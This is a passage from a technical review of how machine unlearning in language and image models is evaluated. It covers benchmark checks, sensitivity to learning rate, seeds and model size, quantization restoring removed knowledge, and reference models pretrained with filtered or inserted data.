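The forget set also must not share questions with the retain set. MMBench, a common benchmark for image models, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. In a random sample of 1,000 rows, about half of the questions in the forget set also appear in the retain set.

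MLLMU-Bench failed this check. With Khan and colleagues' training procedure, the original model answered 18.9% of the forget questions and the reference model 6.2%, a gap of 0.127. The threshold of 0.15 is a matter of judgement, and the benchmark would have passed with a threshold of 0.12. More seriously, all differences between unlearning methods have to fit into that gap, and chance errors on 100 questions are about as large. Chen and colleagues used their own training procedure, so their models might have passed, but the models' nearly equal fill-in-the-blank scores suggest a similar weakness.

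The scoring also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Some evaluations remove the answer options from the prompt and accept any reply that contains the correct letter. By that rule, an untrained model scored 87% on MMBench, and still scored 84% when the researchers replaced the correct letter with a wrong one. Counting shared words can also hide what a model has learned. Khan and colleagues trained models to memorise MLLMU-Bench biographies. These models scored 0.62 on naming the right person, and the reference scored 0. A word-overlap score gave 0.45 and 0.28, because biographies share much of their ordinary wording.

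This is compatible with the high ranking of BLEU and ROUGE-L on the same benchmark, because faithfulness depends only on the order of the scores. A metric can put nearly all models in the right order even if the differences between their scores are small. Such a metric can distinguish groups of models under controlled conditions, but it gives little indication of how much one particular model still knows.

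The last check is whether the training code works as intended. Khan and colleagues put known mistakes into a working training program. Correct training raised accuracy on the forget set by 31 percentage points more than on new questions. Stopping after one pass through the data reduced this difference to 2 points, and computing the loss over the question as well as the answer reduced it to −4. An unlearning method applied to a model from either faulty program would have had almost nothing to remove, yet both programs ran to the end without an error message.

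The researchers produced 234 unlearned models in the experiments that passed. The reference models answered 77% to 82% of the forget questions correctly, because many of the answers can be inferred without having seen those questions. Among the 170 unlearned models that kept at least 70% accuracy on the retain set, lower accuracy on the forget set usually meant a closer match to the reference model's two accuracies. Among the 64 damaged models, which fell below 70%, it usually meant a worse match. At the highest learning rate on MMBench, ranking the methods by lowest forget-set accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by closeness to the reference model.

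Of the 170 undamaged models, 132 were closer to the reference model's accuracies than the original model was, but the internal activations of 159 had moved further from the reference model's. Khan and colleagues caution that this distance also grows with the size of an update, so it doesn't show that knowledge remained. A test with reordered answer options gives better evidence. After training on several option orders of ScienceQA, a set of science questions, unlearned models still gave the correct answer in every other order for 25% of the questions they had apparently forgotten. The reference model did so for 6%. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect didn't appear there.

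### Small models and recently taught facts

Extraction strength and the Unlearning Depth Score performed best in these comparisons, but both results come from TOFU with a model of 1 billion parameters. The image models had about 7 billion parameters. In all four studies, the target knowledge came from fine-tuning. Khan and colleagues share Deeb and Roger's concern that such knowledge may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

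A cut-off chosen on these models may not transfer either. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest treating a model as having lost the knowledge if its Unlearning Depth Score is at least 0.77, the value that best separated their two groups of 30. Nobody knows whether the same value would separate models whose pretraining data covered a subject thousands of times from models whose pretraining data never covered it. Testing this with the design in *OpenUnlearning*, which crosses six datasets with five learning rates, would take 30 pretraining runs.

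## Comparisons across models, training settings and kinds of knowledge

The outcome of an unlearning experiment can depend on the learning rate, the random seed, the model and many other choices that have little to do with the method under test. To measure the effect of one choice, researchers have to change it alone. Few papers do this, and some that come close change two or three things at once.

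### The learning rate

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight unlearning benchmarks for models that answer questions about images, and found that five used the same settings for every method. Their own benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models know from pretraining.

They compared RMU with KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs on the retain set. They scored each method by subtracting its average performance on the forget set from its average on the retain set, using examples held out from the unlearning training. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly won and KL minimisation appeared to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL minimisation won by a wide margin. Two papers that each tested a different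 one of these rates would have reached opposite conclusions about which method is better.

The learning rate can also determine whether a method looks effective or useless. Chew and colleagues tested rejection tuning, one of the nine methods in their study, at four learning rates on image questions about fruits. After eight passes through the data, only the highest rate, 0.0002, had worked, while the other three had left the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on the forget set almost unchanged.

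Chew and colleagues therefore searched for the best settings for each method separately, using only the training examples. This is much fairer than a shared rate, but the search was narrow. Eight of the nine methods have a learning rate, which gives 16 searches over the two models. In 11 of those searches, the best rate was the highest one tried, so a higher rate might have done better.

### Two models and two kinds of question

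The table shows the scores after this search, calculated from the published averages, with each method's rank in brackets. MANU removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −3.8 | −1.5 |
| Gradient difference | 60.9 (1) | 53.6 (2) |
| Rejection tuning | 34.4 (2) | 31.4 (3) |
| KL minimisation | 34.0 (3) | 0.6 (7) |
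| SCRUB | 31.1 (4) | 59.0 (1) |
| RMU | 17.9 (5) | 31.3 (4) |
| MANU | 4.2 (6) | 21.6 (5) |
| LLMU | 1.6 (7) | 1.2 (6) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 (8) | −0.6 (8) |
| NPO | −0.1 (9) | −1.2 (9) |

The rankings on the two models have a correlation of 0.75, so the choice of model matters less here than one might expect from the reversal between learning rates. Gradient difference, one of the oldest and simplest methods, does well on both models. The order of the bottom four methods on Qwen means little, because their scores are within 2.4 points of each other and every result comes from a single random seed.

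KL minimisation is the main exception, but its poor result on Qwen could easily be another effect of the learning rate. The search chose a rate of 0.00005 on LLaVA, whereas the highest rate it tried for this method on Qwen was 0.00002, and the resulting model hardly differed from the original. KL minimisation had also done nothing on LLaVA at a low rate.

The averages also combine very different results for image and text questions. On multiple-choice questions about the forget set, RMU reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 74.86% to 4.54% when the question included a picture, but only from 79.89% to 74.11% when the text named the person or thing instead. Qwen's accuracy fell from 88.82% to 2.48% with pictures and from 86.32% to 83.91% without. After RMU, a model may fail to choose the right country when shown a photograph of Berlin Cathedral, yet still choose it when the question names the cathedral.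 Chew and colleagues conclude that RMU cuts the link between the picture and the knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. LLaVA's 4.54% is also far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model isn't behaving as if it simply failed to recognise the picture.

Results can also depend on which images are used for testing. For each concept, Chew and colleagues used five images for unlearning and ten others for testing. In some cases the methods looked better on the images used for unlearning than on the new ones, with lower accuracy on the forget set and higher accuracy on the retain set. In the examples they give, this gap was much larger for image questions than for text questions. Photographs of a landmark can vary in angle, background and style, so a model can stop recognising the landmark in five photographs but still recognise it in others.

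### Knowledge from fine-tuning and from pretraining

Deeb and Roger's results on random birthdays suggested that facts taught by fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Chew and colleagues tested this more directly by pairing real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones. They taught the models the invented material by fine-tuning, then applied NPO with the same settings to both kinds. Accuracy on the fine-tuned material dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the pretrained material fell much more slowly, on both LLaVA and Qwen. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods removed very little and others ruined the model.

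This is decent evidence that the two cases differ, but it doesn't show why. The pairs match in subject but not in how often, or in how many contexts, each fact appeared in training. A famous landmark may have appeared in thousands of documents and an invented one in a few dozen questions. The experiments also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, for both the teaching and the unlearning. That may make the teaching unusually easy to undo, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning may behave differently.

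They also offer a theoretical argument about how much other knowledge a model loses when it forgets. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights after pretraining, $s_{\text{target}}$ a score for the knowledge to remove and $s_{\text{heldout}}$ a score for other knowledge. Forgetting succeeds when $s_{\text{target}}$ is at most a threshold $\tau$. The *retention cost* is how far $s_{\text{heldout}}$ falls below its value at $\theta_0$.

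Suppose the model learned the target by fine-tuning, which changed the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. Subtracting $\Delta$ returns the model to $\theta_0$, where it didn't yet know the target, and the retention cost is zero. If the model learned the target in pretraining, going back to $\theta_0$ is no help because the knowledge is already there. The target score has to fall by $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$, which is greater than zero, and the weights have to move somewhere new. The proposition for this case makes four assumptions about weights near $\theta_0$:

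- The target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance that the weights move.
- To a first approximation, a small move improves the other knowledge by at most $\varepsilon_0$ per unit of distance, because pretraining has left little to gain.
- Every move of length $d$, in any direction, also carries a penalty to the other knowledge of at least $\mu d^2/2$, with $\mu > 0$.
- The possible improvement is small compared with the penalty: $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/(2K)$.

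Then any successful unlearning within this region has a positive cost:

$$\text{retention cost} \ge d_{\min}\left(\frac{\mu d_{\min}}{2} - \varepsilon_0\right) > 0, \qquad d_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

By the first assumption, the weights must move at least $d_{\min}$. A move of length $d$ gains at most $\varepsilon_0 d$ and loses at least $\mu d^2/2$, so the net loss is at least $d(\mu d/2 - \varepsilon_0)$. This expression increases beyond $d_{\min}$, so setting $d = d_{\min}$ gives the bound. With $K = 1$, $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$, the net loss is at least 0.05 when the target score is lowered by 1, and at least 0.30 when it is lowered by 2.

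The proposition depends almost entirely on the penalty on every move, which Chew and colleagues call a strong assumption. It rules out any direction in which the weights could move without harming the other knowledge. A model with billions of weights probably has many such directions for any given set of held-out facts. If one of them also lowers the target score, pretrained knowledge can disappear without harm to the other knowledge. The proposition precisely defines what it would mean for knowledge to be entangled, but it is not evidence that knowledge is entangled in this way.

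The half about fine-tuning is sound but narrow. It shows that a solution exists that loses nothing the model knew before fine-tuning, but not that an unlearning method will find it, and an engineer who still had $\theta_0$ would hardly need such a method. It also ignores anything else the model learned during fine-tuning. In TOFU, the same fine-tuning teaches the model about both the authors it should forget and those it should keep, so undoing it would delete both. The underlying intuition still seems right, because fine-tuning makes one recent change to a model that worked without it, while pretraining leaves no earlier version of the model that has everything except the target.

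*PULSE* (2025) also tests pretrained knowledge separately, because it may be significantly harder or easier to unlearn than facts added by fine-tuning. Until more benchmarks do this, a method's success at removing invented facts is weak evidence that it can remove knowledge of famous people, copyrighted books or hazardous biology that appears throughout a model's pretraining data.

### The order of training

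Fine-tuned knowledge isn't all alike either. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four orders. They changed only the position of a safety dataset, which taught the models to refuse harmful requests. They then had each model unlearn the refusals and measured how far the average log-probability of sentences such as "Sorry, I can not assist you" had fallen after one pass.

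When gradient ascent was applied to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the fall was 14.9 if the model had learned the refusals first, 7.2 if second, 8.2 if third and 2.9 if last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the model that had learned the refusals last forgot them least. The side effects also depended on the order. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% between orders.

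This seems to conflict with the results from GEMMU, where the most recently taught knowledge disappeared fastest. Both results can be right, because Chew and colleagues compared fine-tuning with pretraining, while Yu and colleagues compared stages of fine-tuning. One experiment also removed facts, and the other removed a habit of refusing. But together they show that recent knowledge is not always easy to remove.

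The order matters for the definition of success as well. If the safety stage is left out, all four orders become the same sequence of three stages, so all four models have the same reference model. Yet the same unlearning procedure takes them to different places. Yu and colleagues prove that this must happen in a simplified setting, linear regression with more parameters than data. The idea is visible with a single weight $\theta$ and one forgotten example with input $x$ and answer $y$. A gradient-ascent step on the squared error is

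$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 2\eta x(\theta x - y),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If two models start with weights that differ by $g$, the difference after one step is $(1 + 2\eta x^2)g$. With $2\eta x^2 = 0.1$, it grows by 10% at every step and is 2.6 times as large after ten. The two models can't both stay close to one reference model while they move apart.

The theorem applies to gradient ascent in this linear setting, and the experiments cover methods that use only the forget set. Training on the retain set as well might make the models similar again. Without it, a good match with the reference model may be partly due to luck in how the original model was trained.

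### Random seeds

Training involves chance, even when the data and the order of the training stages stay the same. The *training seed* fixes the original model's starting weights and the shuffling of its data. The *unlearning seed* fixes the random choices of the unlearning method. Researchers commonly train one original model, run the unlearning method on it three to ten times and report the average. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2026) explains why this understates the variation.

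Suppose a researcher trains $I$ original models and runs the unlearning method $J$ times on each. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ be the variance due to the training seed and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance due to the unlearning seed. The variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

Increasing $J$ shrinks only the second term. With one original model, the whole of $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ remains however often the researcher repeats the unlearning.

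Lanyon and colleagues measured both variances in image classifiers that had to forget a whole class, using 75 training seeds, with ten unlearning seeds for each. For UNSIR, a method that damages the network and then repairs it, the variances of accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 and 22.9. These values give the following standard errors.

| Original models | Unlearning runs on each | Standard error of the average |
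|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Ten runs spread over ten models are worth far more than a thousand runs on one. Training costs more than unlearning, though, so a mixture is often best. For a fixed budget, the best number of unlearning runs per model is about

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}},$$

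where $c_{\text{train}}$ and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ are the costs of one run of each. If the variances are equal and training costs nine times as much, that is three.

Some methods need many more seeds than others. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that estimating accuracy on the forgotten class with a 95% confidence interval two points wide takes an average of 184 training seeds for UNSIR, but only one for a method that retrains on random labels, which produced almost the same accuracy every time.

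The problem is worst for deterministic methods, which researchers often run only once because repeating them on the same model changes nothing. *Selective synaptic dampening* (SSD), which shrinks weights that matter mostly for the forget set, is meant to be one of these. Lanyon and colleagues found an error in its published code, which averaged some quantities before squaring them instead of after. When they corrected it, the variance that the training seed caused in forgotten-class accuracy rose from 0.1 to 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points. They didn't retune the method's settings after the correction, so the result doesn't fairly test how well SSD can perform, but it does show that two versions of a method's code can behave very differently.

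Unlearning results also vary between trained versions of the same language model. Lanyon and colleagues trained five versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and had each forget two authors. With gradient ascent, among other methods, both the general usefulness score and forget quality varied over nearly their whole range. Forget quality is noisy when measured on so few questions, but that could not explain the variation in the usefulness score. Training each new model took about ten minutes, so using several is practical when the knowledge comes from fine-tuning. It is not practical for pretrained knowledge, because repeating the pretraining with a new seed is too expensive.

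In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) found similarly large differences across ten seeds on a dataset of celebrity faces. After the image model ViT had unlearned a random 0.1% of the pictures with SSD, its accuracy on them was on average 55 points below the reference model's, with a standard deviation of 38. The forget set has only about 18 pictures, so each one accounts for more than 5 points of accuracy, and each seed drew a different set. Some of the spread therefore comes from the forget set rather than from training.

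The same experiments show how much a method's result can change with the model. When UNSIR was used to make the models forget all pictures of one person, accuracy on that person stayed 89 points above the reference model's for ResNet18, a smaller network, but only 36 points above for ViT. With another method, Bad Teacher, the gap was larger for ViT, at 18 points compared with 0.3 for ResNet18. Architecture isn't the only difference between the two models, because ViT was pretrained on other images and took larger pictures as input, while ResNet18 started from random weights.

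### Numerical precision

Companies often use *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, to run the model on cheaper hardware. This can undo unlearning without further training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on the *MUSE* models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Models unlearned with methods that also protect the retain set kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, which rose to 83% after quantization to 4 bits. Quantization to 8 bits changed little.

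The table gives some of the scores for the news articles. Copying measures how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the original wording. Both unlearning methods in the table also trained the model on the retain set.

| Model | Copying, full precision | Copying, 4-bit | Questions, full precision | Questions, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
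| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 51.4 |

Rounding also makes the original model worse, so the fair comparison is between models at the same precision. At 4 bits, NPO's copying score was 94% of the way from the reference model's to the original's, so almost none of the unlearning was left. Gradient ascent's scores were 41% of the way on copying and 77% on questions. The reference model's scores changed little at 4 bits, so rounding doesn't create this knowledge.

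Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by the size of the rounding steps. With $N$ bits, the step is

$$\text{step} = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\max|w|$ is the largest weight in a group. If that is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. A weight ends up with a different rounded value only if unlearning pushes it across a boundary between steps. For a weight at a random position that moves by 1, the chance is 4% at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits. As *QUAIL* (2026) puts the same argument, once enough weights fall into the same bucket as before, the rounded unlearned model is practically the rounded original.

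Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to a model's weights because large ones damage the model. The *MUSE* and TOFU experiments used learning rates of at most 0.00001, while the original training of Llama 3 8B peaked at 0.0003. If rounding the weights erases these small changes, it should also repair the damage they did. This happened with gradient ascent, where rounding to 4 bits raised the score on the retain set from 34.2 to 47.7, close to the original model's 48.2 after rounding.

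More sophisticated rounding methods, which use sample texts to limit errors, gave nearly the same results on the news articles. Applying a higher learning rate only to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set did help. On the Harry Potter books, this kept the copying score after gradient ascent at 0.0 even at 4 bits, compared with 17.9 for the usual version. But the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2, so the harm may outweigh the benefit.

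Later work suggests that rounding a model's weights does not always restore unlearned knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) followed the same protocol with an unlearning method that changes internal representations and found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding reduced usefulness somewhat. Dorna and colleagues had found that lower precision restores the most knowledge after unlearning at the lowest learning rate. The risk therefore depends on how far a method moves the weights, and testers can check for it without training the model further.

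### The size and choice of the forget set

Experimenters usually pick the forget set at random. *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning* (Wichert and Sikdar, 2024) found that the unlearned model nearly always resembles the original when the forget set is random, so it is unclear whether the method did anything. When the forget set contained examples with a strong influence on the trained model, the unlearned models differed significantly from the retrained ones. Similar failures appeared with larger forget sets.

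A random set makes a weak test because removing it hardly changes what a retrained model would do, so a method that copies the original weights can pass. For example, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, tested nine methods for removing 100 random classes from a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their representation score uses other image datasets to compare each model with the reference model. It combines how similar the two models' internal representations are, measured by CKA, with how closely those representations match in usefulness for classifying images. From their published results, the original model, with no unlearning, would score about 0.81. Only two of the nine methods scored higher, with 0.84 and 0.85.

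Kim and colleagues therefore also chose the classes that most resembled the pictures in the test dataset, such as those closest to a collection of bird photographs. Removing these leaves fewer similar classes from which a retrained model could learn the same features, so it differs more from the original. The experiments revealed two problems that a small random forget set would have missed. Contrastive unlearning did worse on representations when the similar classes were removed, while its accuracy figures stayed reasonably good. For two other methods, increasing the number of forgotten classes from 100 to 300 left the accuracy-based score almost unchanged but clearly lowered the representation score.

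*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. Its lower bound implies that unlearning gets harder when the result of retraining depends more strongly on the retained data, and when the test for matching that result is stricter. How well a method works therefore depends on the forget set, retain set and test together.

### Small and large image datasets

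Most earlier papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed used small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and removed a single class. Two methods that did well on CIFAR-10 failed on ImageNet: random labelling and SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. Each method's score was the product of four terms, each equal to 1 minus the gap in accuracy between the unlearned model and the reference model, so a perfect match scores 1. On ImageNet, random labelling scored 0.12 and SalUn 0.15. Both reduced accuracy on the forget set, but they also reduced accuracy on the classes to keep, from 80.1% to 14.3% for random labelling and 19.7% for SalUn. A simpler method, which relabels each picture with the model's best guess among the remaining classes, scored 0.94.

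The number of forgotten classes changed in this comparison along with the dataset. The ImageNet task removed 100 classes, while CIFAR-10 has only 10 in total. Kim and colleagues searched for suitable learning rates and training lengths on ImageNet, so the failures are unlikely to come from settings copied from smaller experiments. The results are good evidence against assuming that a method will scale, but they don't show whether the number of images or the number of forgotten classes caused the failures.

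The results of recovery tests can also depend on the dataset. After 50 steps of training on 20 forgotten pictures, the unlearned generators in *UNO* gained less than the retrained model on digits (MNIST), between 0 and 0.32 times as much, but more on faces (CelebA), between 1.33 and 1.53 times as much. One method, also called UNO, gained 0.27 times as much on the digits and 1.36 times as much on the faces.

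The forgotten material may explain part of this. The digit models had to forget the digit 1, while the face models had to forget men but still generate women. Male and female faces share most of their features, so a model that can still generate women has kept much of what it needs to generate men. But the retrained model could also generate women, and it relearned more slowly, so something specific to the forgotten faces had probably survived unlearning. The exact ratios are uncertain because each measurement used only 128 generated pictures.

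### Model size

Few studies of unlearning make controlled comparisons across model sizes. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) call the role of size under-explored and vary it within a single family, Qwen2.5. Larger models memorised more of the material during fine-tuning, and the increase was steeper for word-for-word reproduction than for answers to reworded questions. After unlearning, with both their own method and SimNPO, scores on the forget set were about the same at every size, while scores on the retain set improved with size. If this pattern is general, tests on small models exaggerate the damage that unlearning does to other knowledge in larger models, but give roughly accurate estimates of forgetting.

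*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a smaller comparison on TOFU that supports the same conclusion. SimNPO's combined score was 0.681 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.688 for 3 billion and 0.752 for 8 billion. The paper's proposed method improved these scores by 0.050, 0.097 and 0.045 respectively. The paper attributes the larger gain at 3 billion to SimNPO having removed too little at that size, which would make settings the cause rather than scale.

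The benchmarks make such comparisons difficult. According to the same paper, *MUSE* provides an original and a reference model only for Llama-2-7B, and tests on WMDP use Zephyr-7B, as earlier work did. Anyone who wants to use *MUSE* with a model of another size has to train both models first. Di Gennaro and colleagues also used only fine-tuned material, so nobody has shown that their result holds for pretrained knowledge. Even the experiment on training order used models no larger than 14 billion parameters.

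### From one configuration to a broader claim

If a method leaves knowledge behind in even one ordinary model with sensible settings, that is enough to refute the claim that it reliably removes knowledge. A success supports only the narrower claim that the method, with those settings, passed that test on that model and forget set. A ranking of methods at one shared learning rate is very weak evidence, because another rate may reverse it.

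Researchers could draw broader conclusions without testing every combination of conditions. They could start with one model and facts taught by fine-tuning, then change one thing at a time: a model from another family, a much larger model from the same family, knowledge from pretraining, and a forget set closely tied to the retained material. Each of the five resulting configurations needs its own learning-rate search, extended until the best value is no longer the highest one tried. Five training seeds for each fine-tuned configuration and five unlearning seeds for the pretrained one would give 25 unlearned models, compared with 80 for every combination of the four changes. Testing each model at both full precision and 4 bits adds no training.

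The smaller design can miss effects that appear only when two things change together, as happens with learning rate and precision. With only five seeds and the variation that Lanyon and colleagues measured for UNSIR, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 10 points either side of the average, so only large differences between methods would be detectable. The conclusion would still not extend to models larger than those tested.

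A company that wants to know whether unlearning worked on one model in use can skip most of these comparisons, because it doesn't need to show that the method works in general. It needs to test that model, at the numerical precision at which it runs, on the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

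## Direct measurement of remaining influence and information

Nearly every experiment on unlearning knowledge from pretraining lacks a comparison model that went through the same pretraining without the material to be unlearned. Since 2025, a few groups have trained such pairs from scratch. Researchers can also plant facts with randomly chosen answers in the training data and later check how many of the answers they can still recover from the weights, which takes less compute. Some training procedures guarantee deletion by design, but outsiders have to verify that the company followed the procedure.

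### Pretraining with and without a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the whole corpus and the others on versions with text related to biological threats filtered out. To build the filter, they used another model, Llama 3.3, to extract a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP forget set. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the main corpus. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text in the filtered versions so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

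| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| WMDP biology, without shortcut questions | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

Guessing gives 25% on all four tests. The second row leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the third row, the model never sees the options side by side, and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability after adjusting for length.

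These results give WMDP a baseline it lacked, the score of a model that never read the filtered documents. That model still gets 39.9% on the full set, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Shortcuts explain part of this, since always picking the longest option gets 46%. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored lower, at 31.2%. The comparison is loose because Zephyr is a different model, but it suggests that RMU also stops a model from using shortcuts that a model without the knowledge could still use. A score near 25% is therefore the wrong target for WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

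The two models' scores are too close together to be used for ranking good unlearning methods. The gap is 7.6 points without the shortcut questions and 11.9 points without visible options, both below the 15 points that Khan and colleagues require before they interpret unlearning scores. With 868 questions, each score in the second row has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gap is small partly because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered model once it passed 50% on WMDP biology.

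The models are more informative in recovery tests. The researchers applied *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to redirect its activations on harmful text, to the unfiltered model so they could compare it with a filtered model of the same architecture. The circuit-broken model scored slightly lower than the filtered one on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then trained both on harmless encyclopedia text. The filtered model's knowledge of biological threats stayed the same, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The filtered model is a control, and it shows that the harmless text did not supply the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken model. Deeb and Roger had no such control for pretrained facts.

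Testers can also use a filtered model to detect when a test is misleading. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology text, the models' scores on the threat questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. If an unlearned model's scores had risen in the same way, a tester without a filtered model for comparison could easily have concluded that the old knowledge was coming back.

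Each pretraining run took about 15,600 hours on H100 chips, or five days on 128 of them. A contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining for the project. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

### The choice of filter

A model trained on filtered data is a reference only for unlearning the documents the filter removed. A keyword filter removes harmless medical text and probably misses some relevant passages, so two reasonable filters can produce reference models with very different amounts of knowledge.

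Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much this matters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter removed whole medical documents, while the other removed only the medical tokens within documents. To compare the results, they worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text:

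$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}.$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. Both models count as trained without medical data, but an unlearned model could match the document-filtered one and still retain far more medical knowledge than the token-filtered one. The slowdown also grew with model size under both filters, so a small filtered model may understate how much filtering would limit a large model's medical knowledge. Researchers could report the knowledge left in an unlearned model as a slowdown too, which would be easier to interpret than a difference in loss.

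Token filtering changes more than the amount of training data. In the version with the largest slowdown, Rathi and Radford replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model also learned from sentences with missing tokens.

Filtered models also provide a baseline for the speed of relearning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data. To make some models even worse at medicine, they either applied RMU after pretraining or interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model had to train on before its loss on such articles fell to the unfiltered model's level. The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

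| Model | Loss on medical questions, compared with the unfiltered model | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtered, then RMU | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtered, with gradient ascent during pretraining | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU made the model look the most ignorant before any fine-tuning, but most of that effect vanished quickly. The model that had gone through gradient ascent during pretraining needed 20 times as many tokens to learn the material as one that had never seen the documents. This resistance is useful for anyone releasing open weights, but it isn't evidence of deletion, because gradient ascent on the documents seems to have left something in the weights that hinders learning. The ratio was only 3 at 113 million parameters, so a relearning test on a small model would have poorly predicted the result for the larger one.

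A drop in loss can overstate how much medicine a model has learned. The filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, which can't contain all the medicine the unfiltered model had learned. Much of the drop probably came from adapting to the style of medical articles. Glarou and Jaggi therefore also tracked performance on medical questions, on which the model with gradient ascent was still behind the filtered one when fine-tuning ended.

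### Inserting text instead of filtering it

Researchers can add text to a corpus instead of filtering it out, which avoids uncertainty about what the filter removed. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The *standard* model in each pair trained on ordinary web text. The *perturbed* model trained on the same text plus book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other inserted material. The researchers randomly varied how often each item appeared, from 0 to 256 times, and deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the researchers found no loss of general ability.

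The standard model can then serve as a reference for unlearning the insertions, and the forget set is known exactly. None of the unlearning methods that Wei, Godbole and colleagues tested matched the standard model.

Random insertion also improves membership inference. Unlike the forget and holdout sets in *MUSE*, the inserted and left-out texts in *Hubble* are randomly chosen from the same pool. Membership inference on a model trained on none of them should therefore have an AUC of 0.5, within sampling error.

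When the researchers inserted texts only during the first quarter of pretraining, the final model hadn't memorised them. An unlearning method applied to that model would have appeared to work even if it did nothing. The same number of copies also left a weaker trace in the model trained on the larger corpus. A test on inserted text is therefore realistic only if the number and timing of the copies resemble those of material someone might ask to have deleted.

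A matched reference model takes much less compute to train when the facts were taught by fine-tuning. *TOFU* has one, and *FAME* (2025), a benchmark of invented actors in several languages, trains its own for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

### Facts decided by a coin toss

A matched pair shows what a model without the data would do, but it requires a second training run. A tester can avoid the second run by choosing the planted facts at random. Deeb and Roger's random birthdays come close to this design. The *Hubble* models use a similar one, in which the training data includes one randomly chosen wording from each of many pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The tester checks which wording the model assigns a higher probability.

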